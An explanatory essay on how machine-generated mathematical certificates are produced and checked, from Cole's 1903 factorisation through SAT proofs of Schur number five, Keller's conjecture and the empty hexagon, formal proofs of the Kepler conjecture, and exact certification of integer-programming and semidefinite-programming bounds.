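# Machine-generated mathematical certificates and the trust of people who do not check them

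## What is a mathematical certificate, and who checks it?

A mathematical certificate is a finite piece of data that lets someone confirm a claim without repeating the search that found it. Computer programs have produced certificates alongside mathematical results for decades, and AI systems now do the same, sometimes for famous problems. Anyone may run the check, but hardly anyone does. Most people who hear of such a result, including most mathematicians, believe or doubt it on other grounds.

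The idea is older than the computer. On 31 October 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole presented this equation to the American Mathematical Society:

2^67 − 1 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

Cole's *On the Factoring of Large Numbers* (1903) describes how he found the factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1. He sifted the first sixteen million natural numbers for a factor and found none. He then tried to write the number as a difference of two squares, x² − y², which splits into (x − y)(x + y). After more sifting he reached x = 381,015,982,504 and y = 380,822,274,783. When E. T. Bell asked him in 1911 how long the work had taken, he answered "Three years of Sundays", according to the Mathematical Association of America. In a well-known story, Cole calculated 2⁶⁷ − 1 on a blackboard, multiplied the two factors to get the same number, and received a standing ovation,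 all without saying a word. ThatsMaths' *Lecture sans paroles* (2016) takes the story from a book that Bell published in 1952, so most people learn of even this small result from someone else's account.

Multiplying Cole's two factors takes a patient person well under an hour and proves that 2^67 − 1 is composite, though not that the factors are prime. Édouard Lucas had already announced that his calculations indicated the number was composite. But as Cole pointed out, Lucas's method yields no factors, so checking his result meant redoing his computation rather than doing one multiplication.

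Cole did the work now done by a solver, the program that searches for an answer and its certificate. The two factors are the certificate, and whoever multiplies them is the checker. Nobody has to trust the solver, because the product would be the same even if Cole had guessed the factors. A checker is sound if it never accepts a false claim, or does so only with a known small probability. The trusted base is everything that must be right for a passed check to mean that the claim is true. Here it is ordinary multiplication, careful copying of the digits, and the one-line argument that a product of two whole numbers greater than one is composite.

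Computer scientists use the same arrangement to design software. A "certifying algorithm", as *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) defines it, takes an input x and returns an output y together with a witness w. A checker accepts or rejects the triple (x, y, w). *GraphTrials* (2024), following McConnell and colleagues, requires that a witness be valid exactly when y is the right answer, that a checker can test it easily, and that there is a simple proof that a valid witness makes y correct. The last condition is mainly for people, because a user who cannot see why passing the test implies the claim has to take that on trust as well.

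### Why "no" can need more room than "yes"

Cole's claim has the form "a solution exists". Claims that no solution exists are usually much harder to certify. For example, a puzzle from the 1910s is to find the largest n for which the numbers from 1 to n can be coloured with five colours so that a, b and c never all share a colour when a + b = c. *Schur Number Five* (2017) gives the answer, 160. The certificate that 160 is possible is a list of 160 colours, and checking it means looking at 6,400 sums, which is tedious but possible by hand. The certificate that 161 is impossible fills more than two petabytes (two million gigabytes), and checking it took about 36 CPU years, the equivalent of one processor running for 36 years.

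The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem has the same asymmetry. The problem is whether the natural numbers can be divided into two parts so that neither part contains a whole triple with a² + b² = c². *SAT Solvers and Computer Algebra Systems* (2019) recounts that Heule, Kullmann and Marek found a division that works up to 7824. Writing it down takes one bit per number, or less than a kilobyte in total. Their proof that no division works up to 7825 took over 200 terabytes.

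One can prove that a colouring exists by producing it, but proving that none exists requires excluding every candidate. There are 5^161 ways to colour the numbers up to 161, which is a 113-digit number. The solver uses logical deduction to exclude enormous blocks of them at a time, and the certificate records those deductions.

In complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, a yes-or-no question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a certificate that is short relative to the question and quick to check, and to coNP if every "no" has one. The question known as SAT, whether a given logical formula can be satisfied by assigning true or false to its variables, is in NP because a satisfying assignment is itself the certificate. Most complexity theorists conjecture that SAT is not in coNP, which would mean that some unsatisfiable formulas have no short certificate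 in any format.

That conjecture concerns the worst cases, so it does not imply that Schur's puzzle requires two petabytes. Someone may yet find an argument that fits on a page. Some "no" claims do have short certificates. For example, calling a number prime means saying that no factorisation exists, and Vaughan Pratt showed in 1975 that every prime number has a short certificate.

### From the claim to the reader

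People come to believe a machine-made result through a chain of steps, each of which can fail in its own way: a claim in words, an encoding, a certificate, a checker's verdict, a report, and a reader.

A mathematical claim stated in words may be imprecise. "Four colours are enough for any map" is false if a country may consist of scattered pieces, or if countries that touch only at a corner count as neighbours. Gonthier had to rule out both readings in *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem* before he had a definite statement to prove.

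The encoding translates the claim into the formula, matrix problem or code that the machine works on. To prove a conjecture with a SAT solver, one encodes its negation and has the solver show that the resulting formula is unsatisfiable. If the encoding mistakenly forbids a colouring that the problem allows, the formula could be unsatisfiable even though a solution exists, and a sound checker would still accept the proof. *The Cardinality of Identifying Code Sets for Soccer Ball Graph* (2024) lists three things that people must convince themselves are correct: the encoding, the code that implements it, and the verifier. It adds that nobody can formally guarantee that the encoding is correct. Checking the encoding means comparing it with a claim written in ordinary language.

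A defective certificate does the least harm, because a sound checker rejects it. But the checker may have a bug, and so may the hardware it runs on. Tanswell and Berg, in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, recall the early Pentium processors that divided certain numbers wrongly, a fault the mathematician Thomas Nicely discovered while computing sets of primes. One remedy for bugs in the checker is to prove it correct by machine, as the Schur team did with theirs.

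Someone then writes up the result, and no checker verifies the write-up. *The Cardinality of Identifying Code Sets for Soccer Ball Graph* calls Schur's puzzle "centuries-old", when it was about one century old. That slip is harmless, but a writer can just as easily omit a qualifying clause, which is often where the encoding is mentioned. Readers may take "proved by computer" to cover more than the checker examined, or may reject a sound result because of who announced it.

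### Proof assistants, and two theorems that needed them

Mathematicians can check more of this chain at once with a proof assistant, software such as Lean, Coq or HOL Light in which statements and proofs are written as code. Hales (2008), in *Formal Proof*, describes a formal proof as one in which every logical step has been checked back to the axioms. People, automated procedures or AI systems may write the steps, but only the kernel, a small core program, can accept them. The formal proof is therefore a certificate, and the kernel is its checker. HOL Light's kernel implements three axioms and ten rules of inference in fewer than 500 lines, short enough for logicians to read. Users must still trust the compiler and processor beneath the kernel, and trust that the formal statement, the claim as written in the assistant's language, matches the claim in words. Kernels also have bugs. Hales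 put the number at three to five per leading system over 15 to 20 years of use, and knew of one proof retracted because of such a bug, in a system he did not rank among the best.

Mathematicians had a pressing reason to want this. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map by reducing the problem to a finite analysis, including about a billion cases that only a computer could check. Critics distrusted the programs, and they also had reason to distrust the manual analysis of some 10,000 cases, which turned out to contain small errors. According to an anecdote on lecture slides from the University of Illinois, when Haken's son Armin explained the proof at Berkeley, listeners over forty could not believe the computer's part, while younger ones could not believe the 700 pages of hand calculation.

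A simpler computer proof in the 1990s settled most doubts about the four colour theorem, and in 2005 Gonthier completed a formal proof in Coq. To know what the formal proof establishes, a person must read the theorem, about 30 lines defining maps and colourings, and about 200 defining the real numbers. Coq checks the other 60,000 or so lines. Gonthier did not claim to have removed the need to trust software. The processor, operating system, compiler and Coq still had to work, but none of them was made for this theorem, and other people test them daily on unrelated jobs.

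The proof of the Kepler conjecture strained the refereeing system. The conjecture is that no packing of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced the proof in 1998, with some 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of code and data. According to Szpiro's *Proving the Proof* (2006), the *Annals of Mathematics* appointed a dozen referees, where most journals use one to three. They ran seminars for whole academic years, tested the code for consistency and reconstructed the reasoning for each step, but they could not inspect every line. In July 2002 they reported that they had found no errors and were 99 percent certain that the proof was correct. The editor wrote to Hales that they would never certify it, "because they have run out of energy".

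Szpiro expected the paper to appear with an editorial warning that parts of it could not be checked. According to the online encyclopedia MathWorld, the published paper contains no such note. More than twenty years later, *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) still describes it as appearing "with the referees' caveat".

Hales had meanwhile launched a project to formalise the whole proof, which a large international team finished in 2014 after roughly twenty person-years of work. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, report that they corrected hundreds of small errors and that the original argument for one central estimate had contained a more serious error, since repaired. The referees were right about the theorem, but their failure to find errors was weak evidence that the proof had none. The team also rewrote the proof so thoroughly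 that they do not claim to have verified the 1998 version.

Their own check also has a weakness. One part of the proof ran in a different assistant, Isabelle, and someone translated its conclusion by hand into HOL Light, where it was used as an assumption. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, calls this translation "the weakest link" in the project.

### What "checked" can mean

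People use the word "checked" for at least four different events:

- Someone ran the solver, and it reported success.
- Someone ran a checker on the certificate.
- Independent people ran independent checkers.
- Someone understood the argument.

In 1976, believing the largest part of the four-colour theorem's proof, the case analysis, meant trusting the programs that did it. Schur's puzzle had a separate checker from the start. For the Pythagorean triples, *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes how another team regenerated the proof with the solver iGlucose and ran it through their own formally verified checker. The final check took 2,608 days of processor time. The team states that the result holds provided that the encoding is correct.

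Some checks are also more independent than others. At least three groups have run every part of the Kepler verification, which guards against a faulty machine or a false report, but not against a bug in the software they all used. Mark Adams provided more protection against such a bug by exporting the main part of the proof to a different system, HOL Zero, and confirming it there.

Hales gives a numerical argument for using several checkers. If each of n checkers would pass a bad proof with probability p, and their faults are unrelated, all of them pass it with probability of about p^n. But a mistake in the encoding affects every checker that uses it. If the encoding is wrong with probability e, the total risk is roughly e + p^n. Suppose, for illustration, that e is one in a hundred and p is one in a thousand. A second checker then reduces the p^n term to one in a million, but the total risk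 only falls from 1.1 to 1.0 percent. Past a certain point, adding a checker reduces the risk very little, and an hour spent reading the encoding reduces it more.

Understanding is different from all of these. "I believe in a proof if I understand it," the geometer Pierre Deligne told Szpiro, and running a checker many times does not produce that understanding. A proof can now be certified while people are still far from understanding it. In November 2026, as Fukui recounts, mathematicians certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean before anyone had written it out in full for human readers.

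Which of these events can reassure people depends on their expertise. Specialists in the problem can judge the encoding and may hope to follow the argument, though trying to do so exhausted the Kepler referees, who were specialists. Mathematicians in other fields know what a proof is and could run a checker, but they often cannot tell whether the formal statement is the right one. For any result they cannot judge, they are non-experts, as laypeople are. Hales described being in this position with a 1,728-page paper by the geometer Frederick Almgren. He wondered whether the reputations of the author and editors were enough for him to cite it, and thought he would be very fortunate to work through it in a year.

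Laypeople usually have only reports of a proof, which may reach them well before any verdict on it. Newspapers around the world put Hales's proof on their front pages soon after he announced it in August 1998, almost four years before the referees said they were 99 percent certain it was correct and sixteen years before the formal proof was complete.

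## What must be checked in a SAT proof?

The two-petabyte certificate for Schur's puzzle is a SAT proof, which establishes that no assignment of true and false satisfies a given logical formula. Anyone could check a single step of such a proof with a pencil, but the solver recorded eleven trillion clauses while producing this one, so only programs have checked all of it. They checked that the formula can't be satisfied, but not that it correctly represents the puzzle.

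### Clauses and unit propagation

A variable x is either true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation, x or ¬x, and a clause joins literals with "or", written ∨. For example, the clause x ∨ ¬y is false only when x is false and y is true. A SAT solver takes as input a formula written as a list of clauses. The formula is satisfiable if some assignment of values to the variables makes every clause true, and unsatisfiable otherwise.

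The basic rule of inference is unit propagation. When all but one of the literals in a clause are false, the remaining one must be true. Making it true may allow the same rule to be applied to another clause. Propagation stops when the rule gives no new literals, or when every literal in some clause is false, which is called a conflict.

In a small version of Schur's puzzle, the task is to colour the numbers 1 to 5 red or blue so that a, b and c never all share a colour when a + b = c, where a and b may be equal. Let x₁ mean that 1 is red and ¬x₁ that it is blue, and likewise for the other numbers. Six sums use only these numbers, and each needs two clauses.

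| Sum | Not all blue | Not all red |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2 | (1) x₁ ∨ x₂ | (2) ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ |
| 1 + 2 = 3 | (3) x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃ | (4) ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃ |
| 1 + 3 = 4 | (5) x₁ ∨ x₃ ∨ x₄ | (6) ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₃ ∨ ¬x₄ |
| 1 + 4 = 5 | (7) x₁ ∨ x₄ ∨ x₅ | (8) ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₄ ∨ ¬x₅ |
| 2 + 2 = 4 | (9) x₂ ∨ x₄ | (10) ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₄ |
| 2 + 3 = 5 | (11) x₂ ∨ x₃ ∨ x₅ | (12) ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃ ∨ ¬x₅ |

Every clause has at least two literals, so propagation cannot start without an assumption. Suppose that 1 is red. Clause 2 makes 2 blue, clause 9 makes 4 red, clause 6 makes 3 blue and clause 8 makes 5 blue. Now 2, 3 and 5 are all blue, which clause 11 forbids. So 1 cannot be red, and ¬x₁ can be added to the list as clause 13.

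With that clause in place, propagation starts without any supposition. 1 is blue, so clause 1 makes 2 red, clause 10 makes 4 blue, clause 5 makes 3 red and clause 7 makes 5 red. Now 2, 3 and 5 are all red, which clause 12 forbids. No colouring exists, and the whole proof has two lines:

- ¬x₁
- ⊥

The symbol ⊥ stands for the empty clause. It has no literals, so no assignment can make it true, and any formula that contains it is unsatisfiable. Every SAT proof is a list of clauses to add to the formula, ending in ⊥. No addition may turn a satisfiable formula into an unsatisfiable one, so if the last formula is unsatisfiable, the original must be too.

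### RUP, DRAT and LRAT

Both lines of the colouring proof pass the simplest test, reverse unit propagation (RUP). The checker assumes that every literal in the new clause is false, applies unit propagation, and looks for a conflict. If it finds one, the new clause follows logically from the clauses before it. Most clauses that a modern solver records during its search pass this test.

Some useful steps do not follow from the formula. For example, a solver may introduce a new variable as an abbreviation, or fix the colour of one number because the colours are interchangeable. Such a step may exclude some solutions, but it is safe if a formula that had solutions still has at least one afterwards. The DRAT format ("deletion resolution asymmetric tautology") can express these steps.

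*Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) describes the DRAT test. One literal of the new clause serves as the pivot. For each old clause that contains the pivot's opposite, the checker assumes that all literals of the new clause and all remaining literals of the old clause are false. If propagation reaches a conflict every time, the proof may add the new clause. The paper leaves the justification as an exercise, but the argument is short. Take an assignment that satisfies the formula but not the new clause, and switch the pivot to true, which satisfies the new clause. Only old clauses containing the pivot's opposite could have become false, and the conflicts show that each of those has another true literal.

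A formula with eight clauses in four variables, a to d, shows how RUP and DRAT proofs differ. Assuming that a is true sets off no propagation, so a RUP proof cannot begin with ¬a. A DRAT proof can, because the checker runs one test for each of the three clauses that contain a, and all three tests end in a conflict. DRAT proofs may also delete clauses. The checker accepts deletions without a test because they cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable, and the shorter formula makes later tests faster.

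Most of the work in checking a DRAT proof is finding the clauses that propagate. An LRAT proof contains the same steps and also lists those clauses as hints. In the colouring proof, the hints for the first line are clauses 2, 9, 6, 8 and 11, and those for the second are clauses 13, 1, 10, 5, 7 and 12. The checker only has to look up the clauses in order and confirm that each has one open literal left, except the last, which must have none. Nobody needs to trust the hints, because the checker rejects the proof if one is wrong.

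Hints make a proof larger and take time to compute. For Schur's puzzle, the compressed DRAT proof was 0.88 petabytes and the compressed LRAT proof was 2.18 petabytes. *Schur Number Five* reports that producing the LRAT proof took 20.5 CPU years and checking it took another 15.6, so most of the verification time went into making the proof easy to check.

### Checkers with a proof of their own

LRAT checkers are simple enough that people have proved some of them correct. One of these, cake_lpr, comes with a machine-checked theorem that any formula it reports as unsatisfiable is unsatisfiable. The theorem covers the checker's machine code, so users do not have to trust a compiler, only the processor, the operating system and the proof assistant that accepted the theorem.

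Hardly anyone proves a solver correct instead of using certificates. *Certifying Algorithms for Automated Reasoning* (Bjørner, Heule and colleagues, 2025), a report on a June 2025 seminar, gives two reasons. Solvers use techniques far beyond what people can currently verify, and even a perfect solver can give a wrong answer on faulty hardware. A checked proof deals with both problems because the check covers the individual answer, not the program.

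### A valid proof of a false claim

The numbers 1 to 4 do have a colouring, with 1 and 4 red and 2 and 3 blue. Suppose that a programmer encodes this easier puzzle and mistakenly adds two clauses, x₁ ∨ x₄ and ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₄, which force 1 and 4 to differ. Typing "1 + 4 = 4" into the list of sums would add both clauses.

The faulty formula is unsatisfiable. If 1 is red, then 2 is blue and 4 is red, which the second extra clause forbids. If 1 is blue, then 2 is red and 4 is blue, which the first forbids. The proof is the same two lines as before, ¬x₁ and ⊥. Every sound checker, including a formally verified one, will correctly accept it, because this formula has no solution. But it would be false to report that the numbers 1 to 4 have no such colouring.

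Leaving out a clause is a much less serious mistake than adding one that rules out genuine solutions. If the formula is unsatisfiable even without the missing clause, the real problem, which is stricter, has no solution either. If the formula becomes satisfiable, the solver returns a colouring that anyone can see is wrong by comparing it with the puzzle. So a person who checks the encoding of an impossibility claim only has to establish that every genuine solution would satisfy every clause.

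An easy way to test the encoding is to put a known solution into the formula. The colouring of 1 to 4 violates ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₄, which exposes the error. The test works only where solutions exist, so for an impossibility claim people have to run it on a neighbouring case that has solutions and hope that the program encodes both in the same way.

A claim that a solution exists avoids the difficulty, because people can check the solution against the original problem and ignore the formula. *FunSearch and Structured SAT Search for Weak Schur Partitions* (2026) concerns a variant of Schur's puzzle in which a and b must be different numbers. Its certificate, produced using a SAT encoding, is five lists that together contain the numbers 1 to 207. A reader can check it by confirming that each number appears exactly once and that none of the 10,609 relevant sums has all three of its numbers in the same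 list. The lists also refute a conjecture from the 1950s that 196 was the limit.

### Four large results

The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem and Schur's puzzle are two of the best-known problems that mathematicians have settled with SAT proofs. A third is Keller's conjecture of 1930, that whenever equal cubes, all facing the same way, tile n-dimensional space, two of them share a complete face. It is true up to dimension six and false from dimension eight. Brakensiek, Heule and colleagues (2019) showed in *The Resolution of Keller's Conjecture* that it is also true in dimension seven. A fourth problem is how many points in the plane, no three on a line, guarantee an empty convex hexagon, which has its corners in the set and no other point of the set inside. Mathematicians knew a set of 29 such points without one, and Heule and Scheucher (2024) proved in *Happy Ending* that every set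 of 30 such points contains one.

All four teams split the problem into cases, between about twenty thousand and ten million, and solved them in parallel. The proof therefore needs a part for each case and a part showing that the cases cover the whole problem. It also needs to justify the symmetry breaking, the extra clauses that keep the solver from exploring mirror images of the same possibility.

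| Result | Proof size | Time to check | Machine check of symmetry breaking | Machine check of encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythagorean triples | almost 200 TB (DRAT) | about 16,000 CPU hours | yes, as a DRAT proof | yes, later, in Coq |
| Schur number five | 2.18 PB (LRAT, compressed) | about 36 CPU years, with conversion | yes, as a DRAT proof | none |
| Keller, dimension 7 | 224 GB (DRAT, largest graph) | 14.5 CPU hours, after 35 of trimming | all but the first step | none as of 2019 |
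| Empty hexagon | 180 TB (LRAT) | within the 17,300 CPU hours of solving | yes, later, in Lean | yes, later, in Lean |

Symmetry breaking deserves suspicion because it adds clauses, which can make a false claim provable. In Schur's puzzle the five colours are interchangeable, so without symmetry breaking a solver would explore each colouring in 120 versions. Heule first fixed the colours of 1 and 2, which must differ. He then used the small result proved above, that two colours are not enough for the numbers 1 to 5. At least one of 3, 4 and 5 must therefore have a third colour. To justify the added clauses, he wrote a separate DRAT proof of almost a million additions, which uses auxiliary variables to describe the swapping of colours. ACL2check, a checker proved correct in the theorem prover ACL2, is from the same family as the checker that certified the result.

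The original formula for Schur's puzzle has no such proof. Heule left it unverified because a dozen lines of C generate it, few enough for people to read. Indirect evidence also suggests that the formula is right. The same encoding for the numbers up to 160 has 2,447,113,088 solutions after symmetry breaking, and a fatal error would have to leave all of these intact yet exclude every colouring up to 161. Such an error is hard to imagine in a dozen lines, but this is an argument from plausibility, and the rest of the result has stronger support.

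The proof for the Pythagorean triples problem was too large to publish, even compressed to 14 terabytes. Heule and colleagues instead released 68 gigabytes of files describing how they split the problem. Anyone can use these files to regenerate the proof in about 13,000 CPU hours and then check it. This is a certificate only in a loose sense, since the person checking has to redo much of the solving. Another team rechecked the result in *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking*. Adding hints to the proof took 871 days of processor time and enlarged it from 175 to 389 terabytes. *Formal Verification of the Empty Hexagon Number* (Subercaseaux, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2024) reports that Cruz-Filipe and coauthors have since verified the solution in Coq, including the encoding.

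The proof of Keller's conjecture is the smallest of the four, but it takes more mathematics to get from the claim to the formula. Decades of work by several people had reduced the conjecture to whether certain finite graphs contain 128 vertices that are all joined to one another. Brakensiek and colleagues ruled this out for three graphs, although one would have been enough. The smallest graph took 5 CPU hours to certify, but the argument that it settles the conjecture dates from 2017. A reader who would rather not trust that argument can use the largest graph, which took 14.5 hours and relies only on older work.

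Their symmetry breaking begins with an argument on paper that fixes three of the 128 vertices. No machine checked this argument, which relies on the truth of the conjecture in dimension six, a fact that is hard to express in clauses. To test the encoding, the team also generated the formulas for dimension eight, where a counterexample is known. When they added that counterexample, the solver confirmed in less than a second that the formulas were satisfiable.

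### Verifying the encoding of the empty hexagon

The hexagon problem is the hardest of the four to encode, because points have real-number coordinates and a formula's variables can only be true or false. Heule and Scheucher used a variable for each triple of points, true if the path through the three, from left to right, turns counterclockwise. These turns determine whether the set contains an empty hexagon. They then replaced this formula with one that is much faster to solve. They checked one of the changes only for up to 12 points, and the symmetry breaking only for up to 10, because testing 30 points would have taken too much computation. They regarded the small cases as substantial evidence and recommended a formal verification.

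Subercaseaux and colleagues verified the reduction in Lean. They describe the original reduction as a sketch that relied heavily on intuition and left several gaps. They first defined an empty convex polygon using Lean's standard mathematical library and proved that the pattern of turns determines whether a set of points contains one. Next they justified the symmetry breaking by proving that any set of points can be rotated, stretched and, if necessary, reflected into a standard position without changing whether it contains an empty hexagon. Finally they proved that a set of points without an empty hexagon would satisfy every clause. They did not need the converse, which may well fail, since some patterns of turns satisfy all the clauses but belong to no set of points.

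Heule and Scheucher's encoding turned out to be sound. The Lean team generated the formula from their verified encoder, solved it again in 25,876.5 CPU hours and had cake_lpr check each proof as the solver produced it. The Lean proof shows that if the formula is unsatisfiable, every set of 30 points contains an empty hexagon, and the cake_lpr check confirms that the formula is unsatisfiable. People still have to trust that both programs worked on the same formula.

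The hexagon result shows that one can prove a formula matches a statement in Lean that is far shorter and closer to ordinary mathematics than the clauses are. This qualifies the warning in *The Cardinality of Identifying Code Sets for Soccer Ball Graph* that nobody can formally guarantee an encoding. But a person still has to judge whether the Lean statement means what the theorem says in words.

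This result's certificate is also unusual because only a small part of it existed at any one time. In both the original run and the Lean team's, the solver sent its proof directly to the checker, so nobody had to store 180 terabytes. As a result, a doubter cannot download the proof and has to run the solver again.

### Proof logging for integer programs

SAT solvers now routinely write proofs, a practice called proof logging, and developers of other solvers have begun to do the same. At the 2025 seminar, Armin Biere reported on a track of the 2024 hardware model checking competition, where programs look for design faults in circuits. Every entrant in the track had to produce certificates, and the winner still outperformed the previous state of the art. Wietze Koops presented proof logging for pseudo-Boolean solvers, which work with weighted sums of true-or-false variables, at close to the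 speed of SAT solvers. Logging can also expose faulty reasoning in a run that happened to reach the right answer.

Integer programming has been slower to change. An integer program is a problem of minimizing or maximizing a quantity, subject to linear inequalities, when the unknowns must be whole numbers. Companies use them for scheduling and logistics. Most solvers calculate with rounded decimals, and Bjørner and colleagues note that even the best sometimes return "solutions" that violate the constraints or wrongly report that an answer is optimal. Ambros Gleixner, who works on the open-source solver SCIP, told the seminar that commercial developers have little reason to add proof logging, since their customers want a good solution quickly and are unaware of any problem.

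VIPR, short for Verified Integer Programming Result, is a certificate format for these problems. Szeider (2026), in *VIPR Certificate Construction from Black-Box ILP Solvers*, illustrates it with a small case: make 2x + 3y as small as possible when 3x + 2y ≥ 4 and x and y are each 0 or 1. The answer is 5, with x = y = 1. A VIPR certificate lists the constraints, this solution, a series of derived inequalities and the final claim. Substituting the solution confirms that 5 is possible. The derived inequalities have to prove that nothing smaller is, and they can do so in two cases:

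- Assume y ≤ 0. Half of the constraint is 1.5x + y ≥ 2. But x ≤ 1 and y ≤ 0 give 1.5x + y ≤ 1.5, a contradiction.
- Assume y ≥ 1. Two-thirds of the constraint plus five-thirds of this assumption gives 2x + 3y ≥ 13/3. The left side is a whole number, so it is at least 5.

Every whole number is either at most 0 or at least 1, so the bound holds without any assumption. These lines use all four of VIPR's rules: combine inequalities, round a bound to a whole number, make an assumption, and merge two cases that together cover everything. The checker uses exact fractions, so the solver's rounding errors cannot affect its result.

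Until recently, such certificates came mainly from SCIP, which since version 10 has had an exact mode that can log most of its reasoning. Szeider's program, Vorc, produces certificates using solvers that do not produce their own, including closed commercial ones. It gets approximate multipliers, like the two-thirds and five-thirds above, from the commercial solver Gurobi, converts them into exact fractions and keeps only steps that it has verified. On 69 generated problems, its certificates were on average 14.4 times smaller than SCIP's. On 223 standard benchmark problems, with an hour for each, Vorc alone certified 14 and SCIP alone certified 26.

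The certificate format also needed checking. Szeider recounts that Wood and colleagues found ambiguities in VIPR's specification when they translated its rules into logical formulas. Two programmers could have followed the specification faithfully and written checkers that disagreed about the same certificate.

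## What must be checked in a semidefinite-programming bound?

Mathematicians use semidefinite-programming solvers to prove that some quantity cannot go above or below a certain number. The quantity may be how many points fit on a sphere at a given distance from one another, how strongly two quantum measurements can agree or, in the method of flag algebras, how often a small pattern occurs in a large graph. Unlike a SAT proof, which consists of symbolic steps that are each either valid or not, the solver's output consists of rounded decimals that satisfy the required conditions only approximately. To get a proof, someone has to replace the decimals with exact numbers or bound their error rigorously.

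### Sums of squares

A square is never negative. For f(x) = x² − 2x + 3, the identity

f(x) − 2 = (x − 1)²

therefore proves that f(x) ≥ 2 for every x. Anyone can check it by expanding the right side. A sum of several squares would do just as well, and so would a weaker identity: f(x) − 1.5 = (x − 1)² + 0.5 proves that f(x) ≥ 1.5.

Solvers find such identities by searching for a matrix. A symmetric matrix Q is positive semidefinite if vᵀQv is at least zero for every vector v. Equivalently, none of its eigenvalues is negative, where an eigenvalue is a number μ such that Qv = μv for some nonzero v. A symmetric two-by-two matrix is positive semidefinite if its determinant and both diagonal entries are at least zero.

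With v = (1, x), the expression f(x) − λ equals vᵀQv for the matrix

Q = [[3 − λ, −1], [−1, 1]].

The determinant of Q is 2 − λ, so Q is positive semidefinite exactly when λ is at most 2. The quadratic form of any positive semidefinite matrix can be written as a sum of squares, so such a Q is a sum-of-squares certificate in another form.

### The program and its dual

A semidefinite program has an unknown matrix X, which must be positive semidefinite:

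minimise ⟨C, X⟩ subject to ⟨Aᵢ, X⟩ = bᵢ for i = 1, …, m.

The matrices C and Aᵢ and the numbers bᵢ are the data. The notation ⟨C, X⟩ means multiplying the matching entries of C and X and adding up the products. Every such program has a dual, whose unknowns are the numbers y₁, …, yₘ:

maximise b₁y₁ + … + bₘyₘ subject to S = C − y₁A₁ − … − yₘAₘ being positive semidefinite.

A solution is feasible if it satisfies all the constraints. For any feasible X and any feasible y,

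⟨C, X⟩ − (b₁y₁ + … + bₘyₘ) = ⟨S, X⟩ ≥ 0.

The equality follows from substituting ⟨Aᵢ, X⟩ for bᵢ. The inequality holds because X is a sum of matrices of the form vvᵀ, and ⟨S, vvᵀ⟩ = vᵀSv is never negative. So b₁y₁ + … + bₘyₘ is a lower bound on ⟨C, X⟩.

People who check the bound do not need to check that y is optimal. Even if the solver stops early or wrongly reports that it has reached the optimum, its y still proves a bound, provided that y is exactly feasible.

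The quadratic is a small case of this. Let C = [[3, −1], [−1, 1]], and let the only constraint be that the top left entry of X is 1. For every number x, the matrix X = [[1, x], [x, x²]] is feasible and ⟨C, X⟩ = f(x). The dual has one unknown, λ, and its matrix S is the matrix Q above.

### A false bound within tolerance

The claim f(x) ≥ 2.000001 is false, because f(1) = 2. Its matrix is

[[0.999999, −1], [−1, 1]],

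and the smallest eigenvalue is about −0.0000005. Most solvers calculate to about 16 digits and cannot reliably tell zero from a tiny negative number, so they accept eigenvalues slightly below zero. A solver with a tolerance of 0.000001 accepts this matrix and reports success.

Solvers apply a similar tolerance to the linear equations. An error of a millionth may not matter to an engineer, but a lower bound that exceeds the true minimum by a millionth is false, and a later argument may depend on that bound.

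### From decimals to fractions

A common repair is to round the solver's answer to fractions, project it back onto the linear equations and then test it exactly. Naceur, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Certified bounds on optimization problems in quantum theory*, use a version of this method. Suppose that a solver returns the bound 1.99 for the quadratic, with the matrix

[[1.0100002, −0.9999999], [−0.9999999, 1.0000001]].

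These decimals are already fractions with denominator ten million, so they need no rounding. But multiplying out vᵀQv gives 1.0100002 − 1.9999998x + 1.0000001x², which is not f(x) − 1.99. The projection changes the entries as little as possible to make the identity exact. Here the coefficients determine every entry, and the result is [[1.01, −1], [−1, 1]]. In larger problems, several entries can contribute to the same coefficient. For example, x² is both x times x and 1 times x². The projection then spreads the discrepancy over all those entries.

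The projection may have pushed an eigenvalue below zero, so the last step is to test whether the new matrix is positive semidefinite. One exact test is to factor it as LDLᵀ, where L has ones on its diagonal and zeros above, and D has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal. If no entry of D is negative, the matrix passes. Here the diagonal of D contains 101/100 and 1/101, and the factors give a sum of squares:

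f(x) − 1.99 = (101/100)(1 − (100/101)x)² + (1/101)x².

For the false claim f(x) ≥ 2.000001, the same calculation puts −1/999,999 on the diagonal. Fractions are exact, so the check allows no tolerance, and even a negative number this small makes the claim fail.

The repair worked for 1.99 because at that bound the matrix can change slightly without gaining a negative eigenvalue. At the best possible bound, 2, the matrix is singular, meaning that it has an eigenvalue of exactly zero, which the slightest change can make negative. This is normal, since the optimum of a semidefinite program usually lies on the boundary of what the constraints allow. Someone who can accept a slightly weaker bound can move away from the boundary, but otherwise they have to find out exactly which eigenvalues are zero.

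Cohn, de Laat and Leijenhorst (2024), in *Optimality of spherical codes via exact semidefinite programming bounds*, do this by working out the exact vectors that the matrix sends to zero. The same idea works on the quadratic. For the false matrix above, the eigenvector for the smallest eigenvalue is about (1.0000005, 1), which rounds to (1, 1). Requiring Q to send (1, 1) exactly to zero gives (3 − λ) − 1 = 0, so λ = 2. We can therefore recover the exact bound from the solver's answer, even though the solver's own bound was false. In larger problems, Cohn and colleagues then change coordinates to remove the zero part of the matrix. The remaining part has only positive eigenvalues, which stay positive if the rounding errors are small enough.

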